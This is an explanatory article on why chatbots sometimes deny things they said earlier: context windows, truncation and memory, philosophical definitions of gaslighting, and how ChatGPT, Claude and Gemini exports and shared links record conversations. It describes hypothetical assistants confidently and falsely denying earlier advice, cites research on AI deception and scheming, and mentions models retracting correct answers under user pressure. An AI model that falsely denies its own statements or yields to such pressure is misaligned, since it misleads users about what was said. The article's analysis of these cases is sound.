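# Checking what a chatbot had in its context before accusing it of gaslighting

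## What a chatbot is given before each reply

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude combines a language model, which takes in text and writes more text, with an application. The application is the website or phone app that displays and stores the conversation and selects what to send to the model each time the user presses enter. Users sometimes report that a chatbot denied something it had told them earlier in the same conversation, and some call this gaslighting, which means making a person doubt their own memory or perception. Assessing that accusation requires establishing that the chatbot wrote the words, that they were in the text the model received before the disputed reply, and that this reply was in fact a denial. The second point is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen indicates that it needs checking.

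### Nothing carries over inside the model

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and ordinary use doesn't change them. So when the model answers a user's second message, it has no record of having answered the first. The application therefore resends the earlier conversation with each new message added at the end.

OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", meaning that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. (An API is the interface through which a developer's program sends input to a model and gets a reply.) In Anthropic's example, the first request contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" and is 12 tokens long. Tokens are the units, often a word or part of a word, in which models read and write text. The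 second request contains that greeting, the reply "Hello!" and a new question about language models, and is 30 tokens long. A copy of Claude that had never handled the first request could answer the second just as well, because the second contains everything it needs. UCSB's *Context Windows*, a help page for a chat service at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also says that the full history is sent again with every message.

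*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, the material in its current input, and the logs, profiles and documents that a product keeps outside the model. On that account, "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during use. A chatbot built on a stateless model can still greet a returning user by name, because the application can look up the name and put it into the input.

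Some interfaces no longer require developers to resend the conversation. OpenAI can store it on its own servers, so a program only has to refer to it. Google offers an interface that stores a record of each turn (one user message and the assistant's reply to it), including the model's thoughts and the results of any tools it used. Anthropic is testing a version in which the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The model doesn't remember the conversation just because the company stores it. When a developer chains replies together on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

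The "Hello!" in Anthropic's second request may not have come from Claude, because Anthropic tells developers that they can write the assistant's earlier messages themselves. OpenAI (2025) allows the same in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and specifies that the application, never the model, attaches the label showing who wrote each message. Because the model is stateless, it has no private log to check that label against, so asking a chatbot whether it wrote a message is a poor way to find out.

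### What can be in the context

The context is all the text and other input that the model gets for one reply. In a consumer chatbot it can include:

- the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company or developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight
- custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user enters once in the settings
- saved memories, and details that the application has drawn from the user's other chats
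- earlier messages in the current conversation, either all of them or a selection
- uploaded files, sometimes whole and sometimes only the passages that a search of the file turned up
- tool results, such as the text of a web page that the model looked up, along with descriptions of the tools available to it
- the user's new message

Users see only some of this on the screen. OpenAI describes the input as a list of messages from five kinds of source (system, developer, user, assistant and tool). It notes that users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see either a summary of that text or none of it.

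The system prompt is the best-known hidden part, and even companies that publish one leave some of it out. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model, which Claude's apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats. The software developer Simon Willison gives an example in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it. It attributed the rules to one of several blocks that follow the core prompt, alongside notes on memory, past chats and web search. A model's description of its own input is weaker evidence than a copy of that input, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's own account of what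 it publishes. It also fits an earlier post in which Willison pointed out that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions.

Memory features add text that the user may have typed months ago in another chat. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, stored short notes, often because the user had asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that from April 2025 a background process also drew on past chats, and that a 2026 redesign based the whole system on that process. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

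The application uses separate procedures to add old and recent material to the context, so a chatbot can bring up a remark from last spring and, in the same reply, lack something from an hour ago. This looks perverse to a user who doesn't know the procedures are separate.

### Tokens and the context window

Every part of the context takes up room, and the measure of room is the token. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* takes the sentence "tiktoken is great!" (tiktoken is the company's program for splitting text) and shows how one of its encodings divides it into six pieces:

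t | ikt | oken | is | great | !

Each space belongs to the token that follows it, so the fourth token is a space plus "is". A common word stays whole, while an unusual one is split into several tokens. For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an estimate of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. This estimate is less reliable for other languages and across models, which use different encodings. OpenAI shows a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting taking 14 tokens in an older encoding and eight in a newer one.

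The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model or product can handle for one reply. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward this limit, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses up space with tokens the user never sees. Anthropic's *Context windows* uses the term for the text itself, meaning everything the model can draw on while it writes, and compares it to working memory. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a conversation far below the limit can still have parts missing from the context, because the application may not send all of it. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the whole history and select the relevant part for each call.

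An application truncates a conversation when it leaves out part of it, usually the oldest part, so that the rest fits. OpenAI stated in the October 2025 Model Spec that ChatGPT truncates conversations too long for the model to process, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and that the user "may not be aware of this truncation". OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

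### The transcript and the context are different texts

The transcript is the conversation as the user sees it on the screen or saves it in a file. The model works from its context, which may include much that the transcript doesn't, such as the system prompt and memories. The context may also be missing parts of the transcript. Disputes over a chatbot's denials usually involve these missing parts.

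Suppose someone is painting a bathroom and asks a chatbot for advice over five turns. Before each reply, the application sends the chatbot only the latest three turns.

| Turn | What the user's screen shows | What the model receives for the fifth reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about which paint suits a bathroom; the assistant recommends a washable matt | Nothing |
| 2 | A question about whether new plaster needs a primer; the assistant answers that it does not | Nothing |
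| 3 | A question about brushes and rollers; the assistant recommends a roller | The whole turn |
| 4 | A question about drying time; the assistant advises four hours between coats | The whole turn |
| 5 | A complaint that the paint is peeling although the assistant advised against a primer; the assistant replies that it never gave that advice | The complaint, to which the model then writes the reply |

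The example is scaled down, since five short turns would easily fit in any current model's window, but the rule is realistic. In its guidance for people who build agents, OpenAI describes keeping the last few turns and dropping older ones as a standard technique that is simple and predictable. It lists among the drawbacks that the agent can appear to "forget" earlier promises.

The painter scrolls up, finds the primer advice in turn 2, and is understandably annoyed. That advice is the disputed statement, meaning the earlier words that the user says the assistant wrote and later denied. The transcript shows that the assistant did write it, so the denial is false as an account of the conversation. But it fairly describes the context, because the model received no text in which the assistant gave advice about primer.

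Nothing in the model's input shows that turn 2 is missing. A second painter might have a chat that really did begin with the question about rollers, ask about drying time in the same words, and then send the same complaint by mistake, having got the advice from a neighbour. If the system prompt and memories are also the same, the application sends the model exactly the same tokens for both painters. The replies may still differ, since models usually generate text with some randomness, but turn 2 can't cause any of the difference. The same denial would be right for the second painter and wrong for the first. OpenAI similarly says that in applications developers build on its API, the assistant has no way of knowing how its input and output relate to what the user sees.

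This is also why the common word "forgetting" is slightly misleading. *DiaLong* (2026), a benchmark for very long dialogues, describes anything pushed out of the context window as "immediately forgotten". A person who forgets something once remembered it and may notice the gap, but the model held nothing between replies. The application did not give it turn 2 when it generated the fifth reply.

The context sometimes contains clues about messages that were removed. If the painter had asked in turn 4 how long to wait between coats "since I'm skipping the primer", the model would have had a hint that primer had come up before. The complaint itself is also a hint, though an ambiguous one. An application can insert a notice that it has removed earlier messages, or replace them with a summary. Anthropic gives a few Claude models tags that state the size of the context window and, after each use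 of a tool, the number of tokens remaining. Those tags don't list anything an application dropped, and most of the newer models don't get them.

A model may also have general information about truncation. *AUGUSTUS* (2025), a paper on an agent with long-term memory, includes a prompt explaining that older AI models lost messages once a conversation overflowed and "would have no knowledge of their existence". From information like this, a model could infer that turns can go missing, though not that two went missing here. That would support a more careful answer than the flat "never" the painter got, which the context did not justify. For example, the model could say that the messages available contain no such advice and that earlier ones may be absent.

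Users mostly have to guess how this works. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants said a chatbot's memory lasts for only one dialogue. In current products that belief can be wrong in two ways, since memory features carry details across chats and truncation removes them within one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users running into the boundary between sessions. One returned with a script and grew frustrated that the model did not know they had been working on it together in Google Colab, an online coding tool. Another explained that a laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, and the model offered to continue the conversation, though it apparently did not have the text. A chatbot can respond as though it has earlier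 messages when it doesn't, so a confident tone, whether it confirms or denies, is weak evidence of what the context held.

### What an investigator has to find out

Someone looking into the painter's complaint would first check the assistant's exact words. "No primer needed" is different advice from "no primer needed over old paint", so an assistant that wrote the second may be correct to deny giving the first.

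The next thing to check is whether the advice about primer is on the branch that the fifth turn continues, since a conversation splits into separate branches when the user edits a message or asks for a new reply. Then check whether the input for the fifth reply included turn 2, either in its original wording or shortened, and what else it included. The last thing to check is which model wrote the fifth reply. Because the application sends the history afresh each time, it can send turn 5 to a different model from the one that wrote turn 2, and the two may differ in how much text they can take in and how readily they contradict a user.

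## What an accusation of gaslighting claims

A painter who calls the fifth reply gaslighting is making four claims at once:

1. The assistant made the disputed statement.
2. The statement was in the context when the model wrote the later reply.
3. The later reply denied it.
4. The denial was more than an ordinary error.

A saved transcript usually settles whether the assistant wrote the statement and whether it later denied it, as long as the transcript has both messages word for word and labels who wrote each. The other two claims concern things the user can't see. The best evidence that the statement was in the context would be the company's record of what it sent to the model. Without that record, an investigator has to rely on indirect signs, such as the length of the conversation.

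A mistaken "I never said that" reads the same as a deceptive one, so the wording of a denial is almost no evidence that it was more than an error. A reasoning trace (text that some models produce before they answer) would be better evidence if it mentioned the earlier words and then included a plan to deny them. A pattern of denials that appear only when they serve some purpose would also be better evidence.

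### Why missing words defeat the strong charge

In its strong form, the charge is that the model had information showing it made the statement and tried to make the user believe it hadn't. Researchers define deception by AI in roughly these terms. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a definition adapted from psychology, which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, gives a definition that is easier to apply here. To deceive, an agent must mislead another while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth.

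The painter's chatbot couldn't meet that condition because, without turn 2 in its context, the model had no accurate representation of the primer advice to hide. The strong charge therefore fails, even though the painter is right that the assistant gave the advice and later denied doing so.

This argument holds only if the information itself was missing from the context, not just the original wording. If a summary or saved memory in the context recorded that the assistant had advised against a primer, the accusation could still be true even if turn 2 was missing. The complaint in turn 5 is different because it is only the user's account of what the assistant said, which a model can doubt without deceiving anyone.

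Finding the words in the context doesn't prove deception either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes, and that a language model's beliefs shift easily with its context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A system prompt describing an assistant that never gives medical advice might lead a model to deny having given advice that is in its context. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, warns that inconsistent behavior can come from limited ability or from circumstances unlike those in training.

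### What philosophers mean by gaslighting

Even a proven lie might not be gaslighting. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* and its 1944 film version, in which the lights in a house dim while a husband searches the attic for jewels. When his wife notices, he tells her she is imagining it, and he arranges other small events to convince her that she is losing her mind. In Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026), the philosopher Kate Abramson says that ordinary liars just want someone to believe something, while a gaslighter wants to damage the person's ability to judge for herself.

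Philosophers usually start from Abramson's 2014 paper. In the passage that Philosophy News (2022) reprints, she defines gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, "consciously or not", to make another person feel that her perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". It almost always involves many incidents over a long time. She distinguishes gaslighting, which aims to stop someone taking herself seriously, from dismissal, which is a failure to take her seriously. *Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli, 2023) also describes a power relation, in which the gaslighter dominates the victim by undercutting her self-respect, perhaps without being fully aware of it.

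On accounts like these, an accuser has to show that the chatbot had a particular aim. One false denial about primer is very weak evidence that it was trying to destroy the painter's confidence. Abramson allows for unconscious aims, but this doesn't help the accuser much, because an unconscious aim still requires evidence, most plausibly a pattern across many exchanges.

Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, agrees that the gaslighter must have this goal but pays more attention to why the victim gives in. The victim trusts the gaslighter. When he tells her that she has misread a situation, he implies that he sees it better than she does, and he may support this with fabricated evidence. This part of the account fits chatbots well, since a chatbot that says "I never gave that advice" also implies that it has a better view of the conversation than the user. In the painter's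 case, the painter can scroll up and so has a better view than the model.

McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, objects that underlying desires are hard to identify, even for the person who has them. She therefore defines gaslighting partly by its function of undermining the target's trust in her own faculties. The gaslighter need not intend that result but must intentionally misrepresent something. On this view, a sincere speaker can't gaslight by accident, so the missing turn rules out gaslighting here too, and the investigator needn't decide whether a chatbot has hidden desires.

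Other philosophers drop the requirement of bad faith. McDonald discusses Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky's view that a sincere remark can be gaslighting if it is likely to make the hearer doubt her interpretive abilities because she belongs to a socially marginalized group. In Podosky's example, a colleague hears a woman's report of unwanted contact and replies, in good faith, that it was surely innocent. If a chatbot's false denial can be gaslighting in the same way, whether it is depends partly on who reads it.

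The broadest account comes from the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, describes a choice that the victim faces. If the wife in the play believes her husband, she must conclude that something is badly wrong with her mind, and if she doesn't, she must conclude that he is not to be trusted. The formal version has four conditions:

- The speaker intentionally communicates some claim.
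- The hearer knows, and the speaker is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, the hearer has good reason to think that she lacks competence in some area.
- The speaker doesn't know the claim to be true, and doesn't know the hearer to be incompetent in that area.
- The hearer gives the speaker's word significant weight.

None of these requires the speaker to know that the claim is false. On this account, the missing turn doesn't clear the chatbot of gaslighting, at least if a chatbot can intentionally communicate a claim, which is disputed.

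The painter's case would still be doubtful, because to count as gaslighting, the denial has to strongly challenge the painter's competence. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, contrasts two examples. Telling someone who is looking at a large yellow vase in good light that it is blue is gaslighting, because people with healthy eyesight don't normally make that mistake. Telling a paleontologist that her theory of the dinosaurs' extinction is implausible isn't, because competent paleontologists make mistakes. Misremembering one line of a long chat is an ordinary mistake, so denying that line is closer to the dinosaur case. If the painter has the message open on the screen and the assistant insists that it doesn't exist, the denial is closer to the vase case. But a painter who is looking at the message probably won't give the assistant's word much weight.

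An accuser should therefore say which sense they mean. Some machine-learning papers add another, using "gaslighting" for something users do to models. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) describes prompts that press a video model to retract a correct answer by flatly denying it, claiming expert authority or expressing disappointment. A model that gives in to such pressure might also "admit" to a statement it never made, so an admission is no more reliable than a denial.

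### Five replies that are easy to confuse

Whatever the definition, an accusation of gaslighting requires a denial, but users mistake several other kinds of reply for denials. Suppose an assistant tells a traveler that a museum opens on Mondays. Later in the same chat, the traveler brings this up, and the assistant gives one of these replies.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | What it asserts about the earlier statement |
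|---|---|---|
| "I did not say that" | "I never told you the museum opens on Mondays." | The assistant didn't make it |
| "I cannot see that" | "I can't find anything about Monday opening in the messages I have." | It isn't in the context |
| "I said it but meant something else" | "I did say it opens on Mondays, but I meant the café, not the galleries." | The assistant made it, with a different meaning |
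| "I have no memory of earlier conversations" | "I don't keep anything from previous chats, so I can't check what you were told." | Nothing, since it concerns other chats |
| A silent change of answer | "The museum is closed on Mondays, so go on Tuesday." | Nothing, though it contradicts it |

"I never told you" is plainly a denial, but "I can't find anything" is false only if the message was in the context. An investigator should record "I don't see where I said that" as ambiguous, because it can be a literal report about the available messages or a polite way of saying "I didn't".

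The café reply concedes that the assistant made the statement but disputes its meaning. McDonald calls the dishonest version of this locutionary gaslighting. In her example, from George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, the pigs secretly add "with sheets" to the rule against sleeping in beds, and then their spokesman tells the other animals that the rule was never against beds as such. She doesn't count sincere disagreement about a word's meaning. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify because a person may remember what they meant, while a model usually has to work it out from the old text, so "I meant the café" may be a guess phrased as a recollection.

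The reply about previous chats answers a question that the traveler didn't ask. It may be useless even if it's true, and it may be false if the product has memory features. The traveler can reasonably find it evasive, but the reply doesn't deny the statement.

A silent change may just be a correction, though a good assistant would have flagged it. Both answers remain in the transcript. If the traveler points out the change and the assistant replies that it had said "closed" all along, it is denying that it changed its answer.

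A false reply of any of these kinds could be a mistake or part of a strategy. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts deceptive outputs by subject, including the sources of information, the model's own abilities and its reasons for an answer. It lists each of those subjects under both behavioral deception, in which the output misleads, and strategic deception, in which misleading serves a goal. The kind of reply therefore can't show whether the model was pursuing a goal.

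### Product failure and model deception

A chatbot's confident false denial misleads whoever believes it, whatever went on inside the model. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a company's HR chatbot tells an employee that a holiday was approved and later denies saying so. The paper calls the effect "gaslighting", in quotation marks, and treats manipulation by a chatbot as a threat whether or not it is intentional, which is sensible for a list of things that can go wrong.

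Some evidence suggests that people doubt themselves when using chatbots. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative chatbot design, reports that a few participants excused odd behavior because they distrusted their own judgment or trusted the system too much. Some, especially those who knew little about AI, tended to believe the model's answers and second-guess themselves. The behavior they excused included an unprompted personal question, which is quite different from denying an earlier statement, but that kind of trust would make a false denial more harmful.

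All of this supports a complaint about the product, but not the charge that the model deceived anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that deceptive behavior can do practical harm without an intentionally deceptive mechanism, much as old poker-playing computers cost gamblers money. It also discusses Park and colleagues' broad definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and argues that this definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular output.

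In the painter's case, the missing turn weakens the strong charge and supports the complaint about the product. The people who built the application could have warned the user, or instructed the model to say "I can't see that" when asked about messages it doesn't have. A complaint against them requires the original advice, the false denial and some reason to think they could have prevented the denial, whether or not the advice was in the context.

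*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against passing all the responsibility along in this way, because treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy can't account for the commitments that its statements seem to create. The chatbot itself then appears to be responsible, so either chatbots don't really speak or the notion of responsibility has to widen. This is a real puzzle about who is responsible for a promise such as the approved holiday. But the builders are responsible for truncation because of how they designed the application, and they would still be responsible for it even if the chatbot were also responsible for its own words.

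The two charges also need different fixes. A notice about missing messages would help the painter, but it would do nothing about a model that had the words and hid them. Medicine has a similar dispute. In Harvard Gazette's *You went to the doctor and came out feeling worse* (2025), the psychologist Alexandra Fuss argues against using the term "medical gaslighting" when there is no intent, and points to the pressure of doctors' caseloads. Her concern is partly compassion for doctors, which has no obvious counterpart here, but her point about causes also applies to chatbots, because someone who is sure that the model meant to deceive has little reason to check what the application sent it.

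Abramson writes in her 2024 book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that "people gaslight, social structures don't". People at a company could still, in principle, design a product to make users doubt themselves. Showing that they did would take evidence of their intent, such as internal messages, which a chat transcript doesn't contain. From the transcript alone, the painter can say that the assistant advised against a primer and later falsely denied it.

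## What exports and shared links record

The painter's case assumes a complete transcript with every message correctly labeled. In real disputes, the evidence is often a screenshot of two messages. The user can usually supply something better, such as a shared link, which is a web address where others can view all or part of the conversation, or an export, which is a copy of the account's data that the company provides on request. Either can be good evidence of what the assistant wrote, but neither is a log of what the model received before each reply.

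### Requesting an export

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways for users to get a copy of their data. They can sign in and choose Settings, Data controls and then Export, or they can make a request through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, which also works if they can't sign in. The settings route is open to users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Members of Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces can't export their own data and have to ask the workspace owner. In ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, members can export their own chats once the workspace has turned the feature on, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*. The feature isn't available to Edu workspaces with a data residency setting, which controls where OpenAI stores their data.

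OpenAI sends an email or text message when the export is ready, which can take up to seven days. *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, a user's post from September 2026, describes a wait of three or four days. If the request came from the settings menu, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the same account.

An export can't recover a chat the user has already deleted, so anyone who wants to dispute a reply should request the export before deleting any chats. They should also do this before merging a personal workspace into an employer's, because afterward they may be unable to request an export from the personal workspace or open an earlier download link.

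According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, the export button is under Settings and Privacy on the website and in the desktop app, but not in the phone apps. Exports are available on all individual plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra). The download link expires after 24 hours and may work only once. Members of Team and Enterprise plans can export their own chats if an owner allows it, and the Primary Owner can export the whole organization's data. Anthropic says an organization's export leaves out messages, files and projects that users deleted before the request.

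Gemini users export their chats through Google Takeout, the company's general tool for downloading data. The chats are under "My Activity", where the user has to select "Gemini Apps". The box labeled "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customized versions of the chatbot, according to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. Most people get their download link the same day, though it can take a few days, and an emailed link works for a week. Google also saves transcripts of spoken conversations in Gemini Live to this activity record if the user has the Keep Activity setting on.

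### The ChatGPT conversation file

ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file that includes a viewer for searching and reading the chats in a browser. The viewer should be enough to find the disputed statement. The conversation files contain the details that the ordinary chat screen leaves out. They use JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of data.

The viewer includes some explanations of the data, but OpenAI's help page doesn't list the fields. The descriptions here come from outside developers who have studied real exports. The main sources are *Data Models*, which documents a program for converting exports, and *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, from Portable AI Memory, a project that defines a common format for chatbot data.

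| Field | What it records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier for each conversation and message | Whether two people are discussing the same message |
| `author.role` | System, user, assistant or tool | Who or what produced the text |
| `create_time` | The date and time, as seconds since the start of 1970; sometimes empty | The order of messages and the gaps between them |
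| `parent`, `children`, `current_node` | How messages connect, and where the current path ends | Which branch a message is on |
| `model_slug` | The model's name for one message, if present | Whether different models wrote the statement and the denial |
| `default_model_slug` | A model name for the whole conversation, which can be "auto" or empty | Little about any single reply |
| `weight` | 1 for a visible message, 0 for a hidden one | Whether the user could see it |
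| `content_type` | The kind of content, such as text, reasoning or a web page | Where the words came from |

The model name on a message can be that of the chat model even when something else produced the content, so an investigator should also read the author's role. In a sample record that a user posted in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, the author is OpenAI's image tool, but the model name is "gpt-4o".

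Chats saved as PDF or Word files tend to lose model names and dates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Eleven sent JSON or HTML files, from which the researchers could recover model names and dates. The study has neither for the other eight, who sent PDF or Word files.

Hidden messages, which typically come from the system or from tools, are the closest the export comes to showing the context. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* left them out of its analysis but noted that they "can influence the visible reply". Omitting them makes sense in a study of what users read, but someone investigating a chatbot's denial needs them. The script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats* also skips the reasoning records to produce a clean, readable page. The original ZIP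 is therefore worth keeping, even if a tidier copy is easier to show to other people.

Several kinds of record deserve a look:

- **Custom instructions** have the type `user_editable_context`. If the user once told ChatGPT never to dwell on its earlier mistakes, and forgot about it, the instruction may turn up here.
- **Reasoning** has the type `thoughts`, and each entry pairs a piece of text with a short summary. A separate type, `reasoning_recap`, holds only the line that tells the user how long the model thought.
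- **Tool output** includes the results of running code, the text of web pages and text taken from uploaded files. A sentence that the user remembers as the assistant's may turn out to be a quotation from one of these.

A reasoning record could be very useful in the painter's case. Suppose the assistant had said in turn 2 that new plaster needs no primer because the matt paint seals it, and the painter's complaint didn't repeat that reason. If the reasoning before the denial mentioned the sealing, the model had probably received turn 2 or a summary of it. The lack of a mention would prove very little, since a model needn't refer to everything in its context. *Data Models* also doesn't establish whether the exported text is the model's full reasoning or a version prepared for display.

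These field names could be out of date by the time someone reads their own export. Marty reported in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* that OpenAI began splitting conversations across several numbered files in mid-February 2026, which may have broken older tools. The instructions for an upload tool from the research group Epoch AI list different folder paths for older and current exports. OpenAI has also replaced its `chat.html` page with the new viewer. Portable AI Memory warns that companies may change their formats without notice. A missing field may therefore mean only that OpenAI has renamed or moved it, so an investigator should record the date of the export.

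### The Claude and Gemini files

The Claude export has a simpler structure. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude* describes it as of February 2026, based on an export of 90 conversations. Each message has a sender, a time and separate content blocks for ordinary text, thinking, tool requests and tool results. The description lists no model name for messages, so the file may not show whether the same model wrote the disputed statement and the denial.

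Separate files hold Claude's memories of the user and the instructions for each project, which is a workspace for related chats. Both could have been part of the context. But the memory file has only one block for general memories and one for each project, with no earlier versions, so it probably shows the memories as they stood at the time of the export. Those could differ from what the model received months earlier.

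Anthropic leaves the original uploaded files out of the export, so pond's *claude_ai_export.rs*, a program that reads the export, keeps only references to those files. The program also doesn't link tool results to the requests that produced them, because the export gives no identifier to match the two. If Claude searched the web three times in one turn, an investigator may have to work out from the content which result came from which search.

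Gemini's file is a log of separate exchanges, each with a time, a prompt and a response, so an investigator has to put the conversation back together. Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini* recommends changing the download format from HTML to JSON, grouping entries by the conversation identifier in each one's web address, and then sorting them by time. However, *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) describes one user's file that had no conversation identifiers, and considers reliable reconstruction impossible. The two accounts may describe different versions of the export. Without identifiers, neighboring entries could belong to different chats, and a statement in one of them may never have been part of the conversation that contains the denial.

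According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, Gemini writes three draft responses to each prompt and displays one by default. The export available to administrators at companies and schools includes all three. Someone who finds the disputed words in that file still has to check that the user saw them, because they may come from a draft that never appeared on the screen.

### Shared links

A shared link is easier to verify than a screenshot because the company hosts the page. A reader can check that the address belongs to the company, whereas the user could have edited a screenshot. But the three companies have different rules about what the page shows. The table draws on OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and an undated help page from Google. Google's page still uses the old plan name Gemini Advanced, so the Gemini column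 may be out of date.

| | ChatGPT, personal account | ChatGPT, managed workspace | Claude, public link | Gemini, public link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later messages | Left out until the user updates the link | Can appear automatically | Left out until the user updates the snapshot | Left out |
| How much of the chat | The whole chat or one response | The whole chat or one response | The chat up to the moment of sharing | The whole chat or one prompt and response |
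| Uploaded files | Can appear | Can appear | Left out | Uploaded images appear |
| Who can open it | Anyone with the link | Eligible members of the same workspace | Anyone with the link | Anyone with the link |
| How long it lasts | Until the user deletes the link, the chat or the account | Until the user deletes the link, the chat or the account | Until the user turns it off | Six months by default, or until the user deletes part of the chat |

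Team and Enterprise members can't create public links to Claude chats. They can share chats with signed-in members of their organization and, if an administrator allows it, with people they invite by email.

A ChatGPT link shared from a personal account preserves the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. In a managed workspace, the shared page can grow as the conversation continues. A colleague who opens it a week later may find an apology, or a long argument about who said what, that wasn't there when the user first complained. The colleague can check the message times or, if the workspace allows exports, ask the user for one from before the argument.

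Links to a single response are weak evidence of a contradiction. If the painter shares only the fifth reply, readers see the assistant denying that it gave the advice but can't see turn 2. Gemini's version also includes the prompt, but that would show only the painter's own account of what the assistant had said. In a dispute like this, the user should share the whole chat after checking it for personal details.

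The other details a shared link reveals depend on the company. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links to five chatbots. ChatGPT's pages gave the time of each turn and the model version. Gemini's gave the model version but not the times. Claude's gave neither, but they included thinking text, which the researchers' program sometimes had to click to reveal. These pages date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have changed them since. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which used the same collection, left Claude's 911 conversations out of its main comparison because their format didn't match the others.

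Yan and colleagues found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. Anthropic warns users that archives and other sites may save their own copies of a shared chat, and that turning off the link doesn't remove them. This is a privacy risk for the person who shared the chat, but it also means a copy may still be available as evidence after the link stops working.

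ChatGPT's export includes a file named `shared_conversations.json`, which lists the identifier of each shared link next to that of the conversation it came from. An investigator can use the two identifiers to match the page that readers saw with the fuller record in the conversation file, which includes model names and hidden messages.

Readers can also continue a shared chat in their own accounts on ChatGPT and Gemini, though not on Claude. If they ask the assistant there whether it gave the advice, the reply can't show what the original context contained, because it comes from a new conversation that may use a different model and the reader's own settings.

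### What the records leave out

| | Screenshot | Shared link | ChatGPT export | Claude export | Gemini export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | Whatever was on the screen | One reply or the whole chat | All the account's chats, except deleted ones | All the account's chats, except deleted ones | Saved exchanges, one by one |
| Time of each message | Only if displayed | ChatGPT, as of 2025 | Usually | Yes | Yes, for each exchange |
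| Model name | Only if displayed | ChatGPT and Gemini, as of 2025 | For each message, if present | Not listed | Not listed |
| Custom instructions and memories | No | A Gem's instructions, if the user includes them | Custom instructions | Memories and project instructions, in separate files | Not listed |
| Reasoning | Only if displayed | Claude, as of 2025 | Some | Thinking blocks | Not listed |
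| Tool output | Only if displayed | Varies | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Uploaded files | Only if displayed | Varies | Yes, where available | No | Yes |
| Exact context of each reply | No | No | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Full system prompt | No | No | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Marker where truncation happened | No | None known | None listed | None listed | None listed |

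"Not listed" means that the outside descriptions don't mention the item, which is weaker than knowing that it's absent.

The last three rows matter most for deciding whether the model had the disputed statement. OpenAI's page for Edu users says an export can include conversation files, the files and other assets used in conversations, and account and conversation data. Neither that page nor the export pages from Anthropic and Google say that an export includes a copy of what the model received for each reply. The ChatGPT file does have messages with the role "system", but none of them is necessarily the full system prompt. A hidden message early in the file also doesn't show that the application was still sending it forty turns later.

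The painter's export would contain all five turns, probably with a time and a model name for turn 2. But none of the listed fields would show that the application had left turn 2 out of the context for the fifth reply.

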